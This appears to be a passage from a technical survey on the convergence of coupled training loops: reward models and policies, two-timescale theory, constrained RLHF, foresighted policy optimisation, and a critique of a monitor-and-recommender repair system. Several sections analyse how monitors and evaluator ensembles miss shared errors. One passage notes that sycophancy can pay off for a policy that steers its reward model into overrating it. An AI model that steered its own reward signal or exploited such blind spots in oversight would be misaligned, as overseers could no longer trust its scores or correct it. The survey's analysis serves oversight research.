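$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b\,p_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = c\,e_t + d\,p_t$$

1. The reward model's error falls in a given round if bp is less than (1 − a)e, which means that the ratio p/e is below (1 − a)/b.
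2. The policy's error falls if ce is less than (1 − d)p, which means that p/e is above c/(1 − d).
3. Some ratio r meets both requirements exactly when c/(1 − d) is less than (1 − a)/b. Rearranging gives the condition

$$(1-a)(1-d) > bc$$

4. If the condition holds, errors of e = M and p = rM both shrink by at least some fixed factor in one round. Smaller errors now never lead to larger errors later, so the same factor limits every pair with e at most M and p at most rM. Repeating the argument takes both errors to zero.
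5. If bc is the larger side, some ratio makes both errors rise, and the same reasoning shows that they keep rising.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The right side is 0.09 for k = 0.3 and 0.16 for k = 0.4, and the limit is at k = 0.35.

Coupling also amplifies errors, even when the loop converges. Suppose faulty labels add 0.01 to the reward model's error, e, in every round. Without coupling, e settles at 0.025, the solution of e = 0.6e + 0.01. With k = 0.3, the second equation makes p equal to e once both settle, so e = 0.9e + 0.01 and e settles at 0.10. The policy's error, p, also settles at 0.10, although faulty labels don't affect it directly.

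| Coupling k | Rounds to shrink the errors about 1,000-fold | Where e settles with a label error of 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 147 | 0.10 |
| 0.34 | 1,090 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | never | no limit |

If either b or c is zero, the condition always holds. One of them is zero when people label a fixed set of answers once, because the reward model's errors then affect the policy but the policy cannot affect the reward model. Repeated rounds of labeling improve the data, but they also let the policy affect the reward model.

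Developers usually train the two models in turn, but this doesn't relax the condition. With k = 0.4, training the reward model to completion before each policy update brings e to 0.4p/0.4 = p. The policy update then raises the policy's error from p to 0.7p + 0.4p = 1.1p.

The condition is sufficient for convergence, but it is necessary only if the errors reinforce each other. If a positive e lowered the next p by 0.4e instead of raising it, the two errors would shrink by about 24% per round with equally strong coupling. The shares b and c are also hard to measure in a real training run, so the inequality is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the outcome.

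### One quantity fast, the other slow

When one quantity counteracts the other, their relative speeds can decide whether the pair converges. Let y be how much too long a policy's answers are (negative if they are too short), and let x be the reward model's learned penalty for length. Excess length grows in proportion to 2y, because long answers that score well lead to longer ones, and the penalty reduces it in proportion to 3x. As the reward model trains on the new answers, x moves towards y:

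$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,(y - x), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \beta\,(2y - 3x)$$

If both step sizes are 0.1, the penalty lags behind and the length swings between too long and too short, with the swings growing by about 5% per step. If α rises to 0.5 while β stays at 0.1, the swings shrink by about 13% per step. When x stays close to y, the second update is nearly y ← y − βy, so y goes to zero.

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed this kind of pair in general. Write the two updates as

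$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\left[h(x_n,y_n) + \text{noise}\right], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + \beta_n\left[g(x_n,y_n) + \text{noise}\right]$$

where h and g are the average directions of movement and β_n/α_n goes to zero. The two-timescale argument then runs as follows.

1. Over any stretch in which the fast quantity x moves substantially, the slow quantity y moves by a vanishing amount. One can therefore treat y as a constant and follow x along the differential equation dx/dt = h(x, y).
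2. If that equation leads to a single equilibrium λ(y) from every starting point, x_n gets ever closer to λ(y_n), even though λ(y_n) itself drifts.
3. Replacing x with λ(y) in the slow update leaves an equation in one quantity, dy/dt = g(λ(y), y). If this also has a single equilibrium y\* that attracts every starting point, y converges to y\* and x to λ(y\*).

The argument reduces a coupled problem to two ordinary ones. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reinforcement learning example, actor-critic training, in which a fast critic estimates how good the current behaviour is and a slow actor uses those estimates to change it. Mahadevan and colleagues compare the scheme to a nested loop in which the outer loop advances before the inner one finishes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the timescales separate in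 RLHF when developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates.

### What the argument assumes

- Unique fast equilibrium: for each fixed policy, training must lead the reward model to the same result from any starting point, and that result must change at a limited rate as the policy changes.
- Separated step sizes: both sequences must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and the ratio of slow to fast steps must go to zero. With fast steps of n^(−0.6) and slow steps of 1/n, the ratio is 0.16 after 100 updates and 0.025 after 10,000.
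- Bounded iterates: neither quantity may run off to infinity.
- Well-behaved noise: in the original setting, the noise must average to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance must stay limited.

Neural networks may not satisfy the first premise, because a reward model whose loss has several minima may give a different λ(y) depending on where its training began. The slow equation can also lack a unique equilibrium. The version of the theorem stated by Cheruiyot and colleagues guarantees only that the slow quantity approaches a set that solutions of the slow equation never leave, and that set could be a cycle. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) studies what remains true without unique equilibria. Its simplest example is gradient descent on a non-convex function, which describes nearly all neural network training.

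Separating the learning speeds cannot stabilize the pair if the slow equation is itself unstable. In the earlier example with k = 0.4, the policy's error grows by 10% per round even when the reward model has fully caught up.

The noise premise fails when consecutive labels depend on each other, as with the strict engineer's shift. A Markov chain can represent this dependence. Each data point depends on the one before it, and over a long run each kind of data appears with a stable frequency. Earlier proofs allowed such dependence only under added restrictions. Some required that the slow quantity affect the fast one but not the reverse, and that the noise stay within a limited range. Others used projection, which resets any value that leaves a chosen region. The theorem Mahadevan and colleagues published in May 2026 needs none of these restrictions, and it proves that the iterates stay bounded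 instead of assuming it.

The proof first shows that the fast quantity never exceeds a constant times (1 + the largest slow value so far). Earlier proofs needed a stronger bound, which compared the two quantities at the same moment. The proof then rules out unlimited growth by dividing both quantities by their largest size so far. If they grew forever, the rescaled pair would follow simpler equations that pull it back towards zero, contradicting the growth. The theorem still requires a unique attracting equilibrium on each timescale and a step-size ratio that goes to zero.

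This theorem also differs from RLHF because its Markov chain runs independently of the two quantities, while in RLHF the policy being trained generates the answers that people compare. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) covers a controlled chain, whose behaviour may depend on the algorithm, but it goes back to projecting the slow quantity. It also bounds the error after a finite number of updates and, under further conditions, gives convergence rates for the last iterate.

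### Reward and policy as a bilevel problem

A bilevel problem has an outer choice whose value depends on the solution of an inner problem. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower gives its best response. SAIL, which SAIL-RevKL modifies, avoids solving the inner problem separately by using DPO's formula for the best policy. Other methods keep both levels, so their convergence proofs must show that the two converge together.

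Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, make the reward model the outer choice and the policy the inner one:

$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta) = w\,L_{\text{demo}}(\pi_\theta) + L_{\text{pref}}(r_\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

Here L_demo measures how probable the policy makes a set of human-written answers (demonstrations), L_pref measures how well the reward model predicts people's comparisons, and π₀ is the starting policy. When w = 0, the reward model depends only on the comparisons, and the problem splits into the two separate stages of ordinary RLHF. Otherwise, the demonstrations couple the two stages, because the reward model must also produce a policy that imitates them.

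Each round of the algorithm first improves the policy for the current scores. It then takes one gradient step on the reward model, which raises the score of a demonstration relative to one of the policy's own answers and the score of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. After K rounds with a reward step of order 1/√K, the theorem bounds two averages over the rounds:

$$\frac1K\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\log\pi_{k+1} - \log\pi_{\theta_k}\rVert_\infty = O(K^{-1/2}), \qquad \frac1K\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta_k)\rVert^2 = O(K^{-1/2})$$

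The first average measures how far the current policy is from the best policy for the current reward model. It uses the largest difference in log-probability over all situations and actions, so a value of 0.01 means no probability is off by more than about 1% of its size. The second measures how steep the outer objective still is. When it is small, the reward model is on average near a point where no small change improves the fit, though a better fit may exist elsewhere.

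The proof uses a two-timescale argument with a fixed number of rounds, K. Each policy update multiplies the policy's value gap, its shortfall against the best policy for the current scores, by at most a discount factor γ below 1. Each reward step then moves the target by a limited amount, so the gap stays within about 1/(1 − γ) times the effect of one reward step, or ten times if γ is 0.9. The remaining gap slightly distorts the next reward gradient, and the proof includes this distortion in the second bound. A reward step of order 1/√K balances two errors, since larger steps would leave the policy further behind and smaller ones would leave the reward model further from a flat point after K rounds.

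Both bounds concern averages over rounds, so the final reward model and policy could be worse than the average. The demonstrations and comparisons stay fixed, so the analysis leaves out how the policy's behaviour affects people's future labels. The constant in the second bound also grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. For a language model, a state is a piece of text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so the theorem gives no usable number, although it does give the right direction.

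Li and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit of joint training with a small example. People like two answers equally, and 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but 6 of 10 comparisons favour the first. When training is done in stages with β = 1, the noisy comparisons raise the policy's probability of giving the first answer from 50% to 60%. Joint training pools all 110 observations and gives 56/110, or about 51%. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, joint training reached an average score of 1.17 from a separate reward model, compared with 0.71 for RLHF. These tests measure the quality of the results, not convergence.

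### A safety constraint with a moving price

The second quantity could instead be a monitor that learns alongside the policy, or the weight on a penalty for exceeding a safety limit. In constrained RLHF, developers seek the most helpful policy whose expected harm stays below a threshold. Primal-dual training turns this limit into a penalty by training the policy to maximise reward minus an adjustable weight times the harm. The weight rises while harm exceeds the threshold and falls while harm is below it.

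Near the solution, let x be the policy's excess harm and z the excess price. If the KL penalty pulls the policy back with strength m, one step of size η is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,(m x + z), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta\,x$$

A high harm penalty reduces harm, but the penalty keeps rising until harm falls below the limit, so the policy overshoots. With m = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the resulting cycles double in size about every 280 steps. They would shrink if η were below 0.05, so a weak KL penalty again requires small steps.

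*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that standard primal-dual methods generally guarantee convergence here only for the average of the policy's versions during training, not for the last one, even if the policy's objective is strongly concave. This matters more for safety than for style, because the average can stay within the limit while the version in use exceeds it. The paper proposes correcting each update with a prediction of the next gradient. A simple form uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which in the example above turns the growth into a decline of about 0.8% per step. The paper proves last-iterate convergence for policies whose probabilities can be adjusted directly, but a neural network's probabilities change only through its shared weights.

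### The term that standard training leaves out

A reward model and a policy can satisfy every premise of the two-timescale argument and still converge to a bad point. Suppose people rate an answer of y hundred words at U(y) = 4y − y², which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can only multiply the length by a weight w, so it can't represent this curve. A penalty of 0.1y² replaces the KL penalty. After each small policy update, developers refit the reward model to people's ratings of the current answers, which gives w = U(y)/y = 4 − y.

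Standard training treats w as fixed while it updates the policy. The gradient is w − 0.2y, which equals 4 − 1.2y after refitting, so the length settles at 333 words. People rate those answers 2.2, compared with 4 for answers of 200 words. The reward model also predicts 2.2, so a test of its accuracy on current answers would find no error. But its slope is wrong, because its scores still rise with length while people's ratings fall.

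If the policy update accounts for the refitting, the true objective is U(y) − 0.1y², because the refitted score of the current answer always equals U(y). Its gradient, 4 − 2.2y, is zero at 182 words, where the rating is 3.97. This gradient differs from the one that ignores refitting by −y, which comes from the effect of answer length on the reward model's next weight.

Gauthier and colleagues derive this missing term in general. They make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, the opposite order from Li and colleagues, because in their loop the policy generates the reward model's training data. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, φ\*(θ) for the reward model fitted to that policy's answers, and J for the penalised reward, then

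$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}$$

Standard methods such as PPO follow only the first term. The second, the parameter-steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's parameters on the policy's average score by the policy's effect on those parameters. In the length example, these two effects are y and −1.

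They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then retrains on those answers. By the time the reward model has corrected one error, the policy may already have moved to another region that the model scores inaccurately. Their proof of a suboptimal equilibrium covers only a linear reward model and an idealised policy that jumps straight to its best response. In that case, the policy stays on the line set by the direction of the reward model's random initial weights and settles beyond the best point on that line.

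In their simulations, collapse depended on the reward model's limits. In a ten-dimensional task with known ratings, a policy trained against a small network (two layers of 32 units) improved at first, then drifted away from the optimum. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem, as did training the small network on all past data. Increasing the small network's memory from 1 to 500 recent samples did not reliably help. There may therefore be little collapse to prevent when the reward model is large and trained on the full history of comparisons.

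Including the steering term also doesn't automatically serve people better. If a reward model minimises squared error and can add a constant to all its scores, its average score on the policy's answers equals their average rating. Maximising that score therefore maximises the average rating, even though the ratings may be systematically wrong. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee this equality, because it depends only on differences between scores, so an added constant cancels out. Gauthier and colleagues note that sycophancy can be an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

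### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with a weight γ. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter of the reward model, so they approximate it. They replace that matrix with the identity, and they count only the effect of training on an answer on that answer's own score. For numerical ratings, the correction for an answer y becomes

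$$-\left(r_\varphi(y) - U(y)\right)\lVert\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(y)\rVert^2$$

It penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, most strongly where one training example would change the score a lot. In the length example, γ = 0.3 brings the answers to 182 words, the same length as with the exact term. A γ of 0.1 leaves them at 231 words, and a γ of 1 shortens them to 134, so the weight needs tuning.

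This formula contains the true rating U, which nobody has for a new answer. A variant, lookahead FPO, estimates the error by comparing two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high, and the policy's update treats the answer as still somewhat overrated.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of the starting model replaced the human judges, favoring answers it assigned a higher probability. After training, a larger model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

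| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the judge's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is strong, but it relies on information that a real loop lacks. The lookahead version has a win rate of 52.5%, with ties counted as half a win. Its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 on a two-sided test. This version still depends on the judge, because the reward model trains on the judge's labels and only the correction doesn't use them.

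Both results are harder to interpret because the judge's preferences are the starting model's own probabilities, so a correction towards them also holds the policy near its starting point. The published win rates compare the trained models only with each other, so they do not show whether any of them improved on the untrained one. Some of the sample answers from the stronger version are refusals. For example, it did not answer whether common vaccines alter DNA, a question the model with standard training answered correctly.

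The derivation also requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex. Otherwise the best-fitting reward model may not be unique, and its response to a change in the policy may have no well-defined derivative. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this condition does not hold globally for large neural reward models. It failed even in their small network, where the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 checkpoints they examined. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one with the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This suggests that the approximation loses little in a network of this size, but both corrections come from a formula that assumes the strong convexity this network lacked.

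## A model and its monitor improving together

A policy can also learn alongside a monitor, which tracks the policy's performance and decides when to retrain it. If the monitor misses a problem, the policy keeps its errors, and needless retraining can add new ones. Gaikwad and Doke claim that both parts converge in NPO, the data-centre repair system whose score update was the earlier example of the simplest feedback loop. They say the recommendations come to match what operators want, and the monitor comes to act as an ideal supervisor would. They also report results from a year of use.

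### How NPO decides what to recommend

NPO stands for Network Performance Optimizer. A large data centre has thousands of links, servers and switches, and operators must decide whether to remove a faulty one or leave it running. NPO shows operators a proposed repair if the repair's score R is above a threshold and separate safety rules allow it. For example, those rules can block the removal of a link that has few backups. NPO cannot override them.

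Besides setting the target for the score, each response from an operator counts towards an "alignment loss".

| Response | Target y for the score | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skipped | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Override | 0 | 1 |

For likes, neutral responses and overrides, the loss is 1 − y, where y is the target. Skipped responses have a target of 0.3, so the same formula would give a loss of 0.7, but their recorded loss is 0.3. Skipping a recommendation therefore pulls its score lower than a neutral response would, yet adds less to the recorded loss.

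NPO chooses its threshold from five values between 0.5 and 0.9 by Thompson sampling, a method for learning which of several options works best. For each threshold, it counts the likes and overrides received and draws a random success rate that is plausible given those counts. It then uses the threshold with the highest draw.

This rule favours caution. Suppose three equally common repairs have approval rates of 95%, 75% and 55%, and their scores match those rates. With a threshold of 0.5, all three are shown and operators like 75% of what they see. With a threshold of 0.9, only the best repair is shown and operators like it 95% of the time. Thompson sampling would increasingly choose high thresholds and hide a repair that operators approve 75% of the time. Hiding it carries no penalty, because a repair that nobody sees gets neither a like nor an override.

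The monitor looks at the history of the alignment loss and decides whether to retrain. Gaikwad and Doke measure its quality by monitoring fidelity:

$$\mathcal{F} = P(A_t = G_t)$$

where A is the action the monitor takes and G is the action an ideal supervisor would take.

### Why the loss does not vanish

The convergence theorem for the scores has four premises: a label arrives at every step, operators' preferences stay the same, the noise is bounded and averages to zero, and the step size is fixed or decays slowly. Its conclusions are that R approaches the mean label and that the loss, now defined as |y − R|, goes to zero. The second conclusion fails if labels keep varying, as the earlier example of a repair with 80% approval showed.

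The same happens with all four responses. Suppose operators like a repair 70% of the time and give each of the other three responses 10% of the time, and the target for a skipped repair is 0.3. The mean label is then 0.78. Even when R is exactly 0.78, the average of |y − R| is 0.31. The loss in the table averages 0.18 and doesn't depend on R, so learning a better score for this repair cannot reduce it. With a fixed step of 0.1, R also keeps varying around 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.08.

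A correct version of the theorem would use step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions and replace the loss with the excess loss, which is the expected squared loss minus the variance of the labels. The excess loss equals (R − μ)², where μ is the mean label, and it does go to zero.

The assumption that a label arrives at every step conflicts with the threshold. NPO has no lower threshold, so a repair whose score falls below 0.5 never reappears and gets no more labels, as in the earlier loop that stopped collecting them. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that learners who see the correct label only when they predict "yes" can still learn any class of rules that is learnable with full feedback, even without randomising. Learning is therefore possible with hidden labels, but NPO's score update includes no exploration.

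The assumption of fixed preferences also conflicts with the purpose of the system. Gaikwad and Doke describe a setting in which preferences, policies and actions "co-evolve under feedback". Their argument is a proof sketch, and they leave convergence rates to future work.

### A monitor that can only do one thing

The theorem about the monitor starts from the premise that monitoring fidelity approaches 1 and concludes that the monitor takes the ideal action with high probability. That is just the definition of fidelity. The proof sketch attempts something more useful, which is to derive high fidelity from the falling loss:

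1. The loss goes to zero, so the monitor eventually sees only small losses.
2. The rule π that turns the monitor's reading into an action is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most K times the change in its input.
3. The monitor's actions therefore stay close to the ideal ones.

The first step relies on the loss vanishing, which doesn't happen under noise. The second step doesn't work for discrete actions. Suppose the monitor outputs 0 for "wait" and 1 for "retrain", and its Lipschitz constant K is 10. Two losses that differ by less than 0.1 then produce outputs that differ by less than 1, so they must produce the same action. Moving from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1 in twelve equal steps therefore never changes the action. The same argument works for any K with enough steps, so a Lipschitz monitor that reads a continuous loss must always retrain or never retrain.

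If the jump were elsewhere, for instance if the monitor compared the loss with a limit before passing the result to π, a small error in the measured loss could flip the action, and step 3 would no longer follow.

A margin between the true average loss and the limit for retraining would be a better premise than continuity. Suppose retraining is ideal when the average loss exceeds a limit of 0.35, and the true average is 0.32, as for the repair with 80% approval. A monitor that averages 50 labels retrains by mistake 19% of the time, and one that averages 500 does so 0.3% of the time. The monitor's fidelity approaches 1 as it averages more labels, if the true loss stays some distance from the limit. If the true loss is exactly at the limit, the decision remains close to a coin toss however many labels the monitor averages.

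Even this repair assumes that someone knows the ideal action. Gaikwad and Doke assume a known reference policy for G, but a monitor with access to that policy could just follow it. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ideal action is usually unknown because it depends on the cost of retraining relative to the cost of errors, and on how well both the old and the new model will perform in future. Suppose retraining would cut the error rate from 8% to 5% and costs as much as one week with ten extra percentage points of errors. Retraining is worthwhile only if the improvement lasts at least four weeks, which the monitor can't observe when it has to decide. The paper's method forecasts future performance, with its uncertainty, and judges a retraining schedule by its total cost. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

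### Ninety-nine per cent for doing nothing

If the loss vanished, the ideal supervisor would presumably stop retraining, and a monitor that never acts would reach a fidelity of 1. The problem also arises with ordinary losses when retraining is rarely needed. The table compares three monitors over 10,000 decisions, where retraining is needed in 100 of them. The last column assumes that missing a needed retraining is 50 times as bad as retraining needlessly.

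| Monitor | Needed retrainings missed | Needless retrainings | Fidelity | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrains | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 5,000 |
| Retrains at random 1% of the time | 99 | 99 | 98.0% | 5,049 |
| Detects 90% of needs, with 2% false alarms | 10 | 198 | 97.9% | 698 |

The useful monitor has the lowest fidelity of the three. Reporting missed needs and false alarms separately would reveal the difference, as would weighting each mistake by its seriousness.

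Fidelity can also rise without any improvement in the monitor. If better scores reduce the share of decisions that call for retraining from 5% to 1%, the fidelity of a monitor that never calls for retraining rises from 95% to 99%. In Gaikwad and Doke's simulations, monitoring fidelity rose as the alignment loss fell, which they take as support for their claim that aligning the monitor reduces to aligning the recommender. The same pattern could arise simply because fewer decisions called for retraining.

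### Adding up two corrections

The remaining theorem combines learning from feedback with the monitor's interventions. It assumes that the loss L obeys

$$L_{t+1} \le L_t - (\alpha F_t + \beta M_t)$$

where F is the reduction from feedback, M is the reduction from monitoring, and α and β are fixed positive rates. F and M are never negative and increase with the loss. (The proof sketch describes them as decreasing functions of the loss, which contradicts the premise.)

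If F and M are fixed, strictly increasing functions of L, the loss goes to zero. It can never rise, so it approaches some limit. That limit can't be positive, because every round would then remove at least a fixed amount and the loss would eventually fall below it. But the inequality assumes that neither feedback nor retraining ever makes the loss worse, which is most of what a convergence proof would have to show. One mistaken override that triggers retraining could violate that assumption.

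Another conclusion of the theorem is at least linear convergence, which usually means that the loss shrinks by a fixed factor each round. The premises don't guarantee this. With the monitor off, α = 0.1 and a starting loss of 1, the loss falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds if F = L. If F = L², which also increases with the loss, it takes about a thousand rounds.

To see what noise does, let F and M both equal L and suppose that noisy labels add ξ to the loss in each round:

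$$L_{t+1} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,L_t + \xi$$

The loss then settles where the reduction equals the addition, at ξ/(α + β). With α = 0.08, β = 0.02 and ξ = 0.01, it settles at 0.10. Without the monitor it would settle at 0.125, so the monitor lowers the final loss but doesn't bring it to zero.

The monitor can also raise the floor. If its interventions add another 0.005 of noise per round, the loss settles at 0.15, which is higher than it would be without a monitor. A monitor helps only if the noise it adds, divided by β, is less than the floor without a monitor. Gaikwad and Doke acknowledge that they have not yet analysed how sensitive this result is to noisy feedback.

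Liu's extended Robbins–Siegmund theorem makes this argument rigorous for shrinking steps. If the pull towards zero and the noise are both proportional to the step size, the loss approaches the interval from 0 to ξ/a, where a is the strength of the pull.

The interval result also requires that no single change in the loss be large compared with the step size. In Liu's counterexample, a spike of size n^(1/4) arrives at step n with probability 1/n. The average noise is as small as the theorem requires, but the spikes never stop and keep getting larger. NPO's loss cannot exceed 1, but rare large spikes could still push it out of the interval repeatedly.

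### When the monitor learns from the same labels

In NPO, the monitor uses the same feedback as the recommender. If engineers approve 80% of repairs of some type but only 60% are correct, the score settles near 0.8. New labels also average 0.8, so the monitor detects no error. Checking the actual outcomes of about 50 repairs would probably reveal the gap.

Gaikwad and Doke acknowledge that both the recommender and the monitor need trustworthy supervision, and warn that without it the monitor may reinforce bad behaviour. They think it is reasonable to assume such supervision in data centres, where logs record who overrode what and engineers investigate the causes of failures. Those investigations could supply the independent evidence that the monitor needs, but the theorem does not include them. Gaikwad's later *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* addresses biased feedback directly.

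How much a second checker helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

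If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time in 0.5% of cases. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises this to 2.1%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors and so catches none of the false claims the better model misses.

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text outputs of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both were wrong. When simple classifiers read the models' internal activations, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, while the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. The accuracy of the second checker can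 therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If both models accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both are wrong about the same one of these claims. Counting such contradictions gives a lower bound on the number of shared errors. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

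Adding more monitors has the same limit. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging their verdicts still cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel is much more consistent than a single evaluator but almost as biased. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

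*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that evaluators' scores alone cannot identify an error they all share. If every evaluator overrates an answer by 0.2, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were 0.2 better and no evaluator had erred. This is the two-world argument applied to evaluators instead of labellers, and the remedy is again outside evidence or further assumptions. A single noisy outside measure isn't enough to estimate the size of the shared errors, because its noise looks the same as an error common to all the evaluators. Two outside measures can separate the shared errors from the measures' noise if their errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. For NPO, these measures might be the measured effect of a repair on traffic and a later investigation by engineers who did not see the original recommendation.

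### What a joint proof would need

Standard theorems for two coupled updates start with an equation for each. *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025), for example, assumes that both updates are contractions, along with the usual two-timescale conditions on noise and step sizes. Gaikwad and Doke give an equation for the score but not for how the monitor learns. A joint proof would need that second equation and a bound on how much each part's errors disturb the other, as in the coupled-error condition for a reward model and a policy.

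Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a related problem. An agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one altogether. The agent never sees these payoffs. They prove that both the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's performance and the share of rounds in which it asks for help go to zero.

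The algorithm queries the mentor at random with a small probability, so it keeps receiving labels even where it would otherwise act alone. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the planned action. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the loss from each. If one number describes each situation, then over T rounds the algorithm makes on the order of T^(1/3) mistakes, each with a loss of about T^(−2/3). The total loss is on the order of T^(−1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, so it shrinks as T grows.

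The continuity premise here applies to payoffs. Using the mentor's action from a similar situation must give nearly the same payoff, but the best action can change abruptly between situations. This avoids the flaw in NPO's Lipschitz premise. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this restriction, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

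However, their guarantee improves slowly with more rounds. When one number describes each situation, halving the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor takes 64 times as many rounds. With ten numbers, it takes about four trillion times as many. The theorem also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it offers no protection against the mentor's mistakes.

A similar theorem for NPO would have to show that the excess loss goes to zero, with enough exploration for every score to keep receiving labels. It would also have to bound the monitor's missed needs and false alarms separately, using evidence independent of the operators' labels and a margin around the point where the ideal action changes.

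### Sixteen overrides in a year

Gaikwad and Doke describe their work as a proof of concept and not a full production system, but also state that operational teams use NPO in production. They reconcile these statements in an appendix. Some components, such as override logging, threshold tuning and safety checks, run in real data centres, which is where the deployment figures come from. The learning curves and convergence plots are simulated.

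In the simulation, an artificial operator has a true score for each situation and gives a like when R is close to that score and an override when R is far from it. This makes a vanishing loss much easier to achieve. Suppose the true score is 0.8 and the operator likes anything within 0.2 of it. If R starts at 0.8, likes pull it towards 1, but the gap never exceeds 0.2, so every later response is a like with a loss of zero. A real repair with an approval rate of 80%, however, would keep getting overrides.

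Over 12 months of NPO's deployment, operators overrode 16 recommendations, fewer than 1% of the total, and each override triggered retraining. The safety rules rejected fewer than 0.5% of recommendations. For incidents of degraded performance, the average time to repair fell by 33%, and diagnosis took half as long. NPO also predicted 88% of traffic imbalances (recall), and 92% of its warnings were correct (precision).

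These are encouraging signs that operators find the system useful, but they don't measure convergence or monitoring fidelity. A low override rate could result from good recommendations, a high threshold, or operators skipping bad suggestions instead of overriding them.

Average repair time is also an unreliable measure. Suppose nine incidents take 30 minutes each and a tenth takes 480 minutes, for an average of 75. If the tenth had taken 230 minutes, the average would have been 50, a third lower. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report from Google, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to show that average repair time is poorly suited to judging trends in production incidents. In a 2025 talk, de Vesine and Luck, engineers at the software company Datadog, warned that repair times and raw incident counts mislead when incidents are rare.

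Sixteen overrides are too few to establish a trend. Gaikwad and Doke report only the yearly total. Suppose that 11 overrides came in the first half of the year and 5 in the second, and that both halves had the same number of recommendations. If the override rate had not changed, each override would be equally likely to fall in either half, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.21. Only a split of 13 to 3 or one more uneven would have a probability below the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if the true rate had halved between the two periods, 16 overrides would produce such a split only about 17% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that change would require around 70 overrides, which would take more than four years at the reported rate.

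## Evidence from training loops at scale

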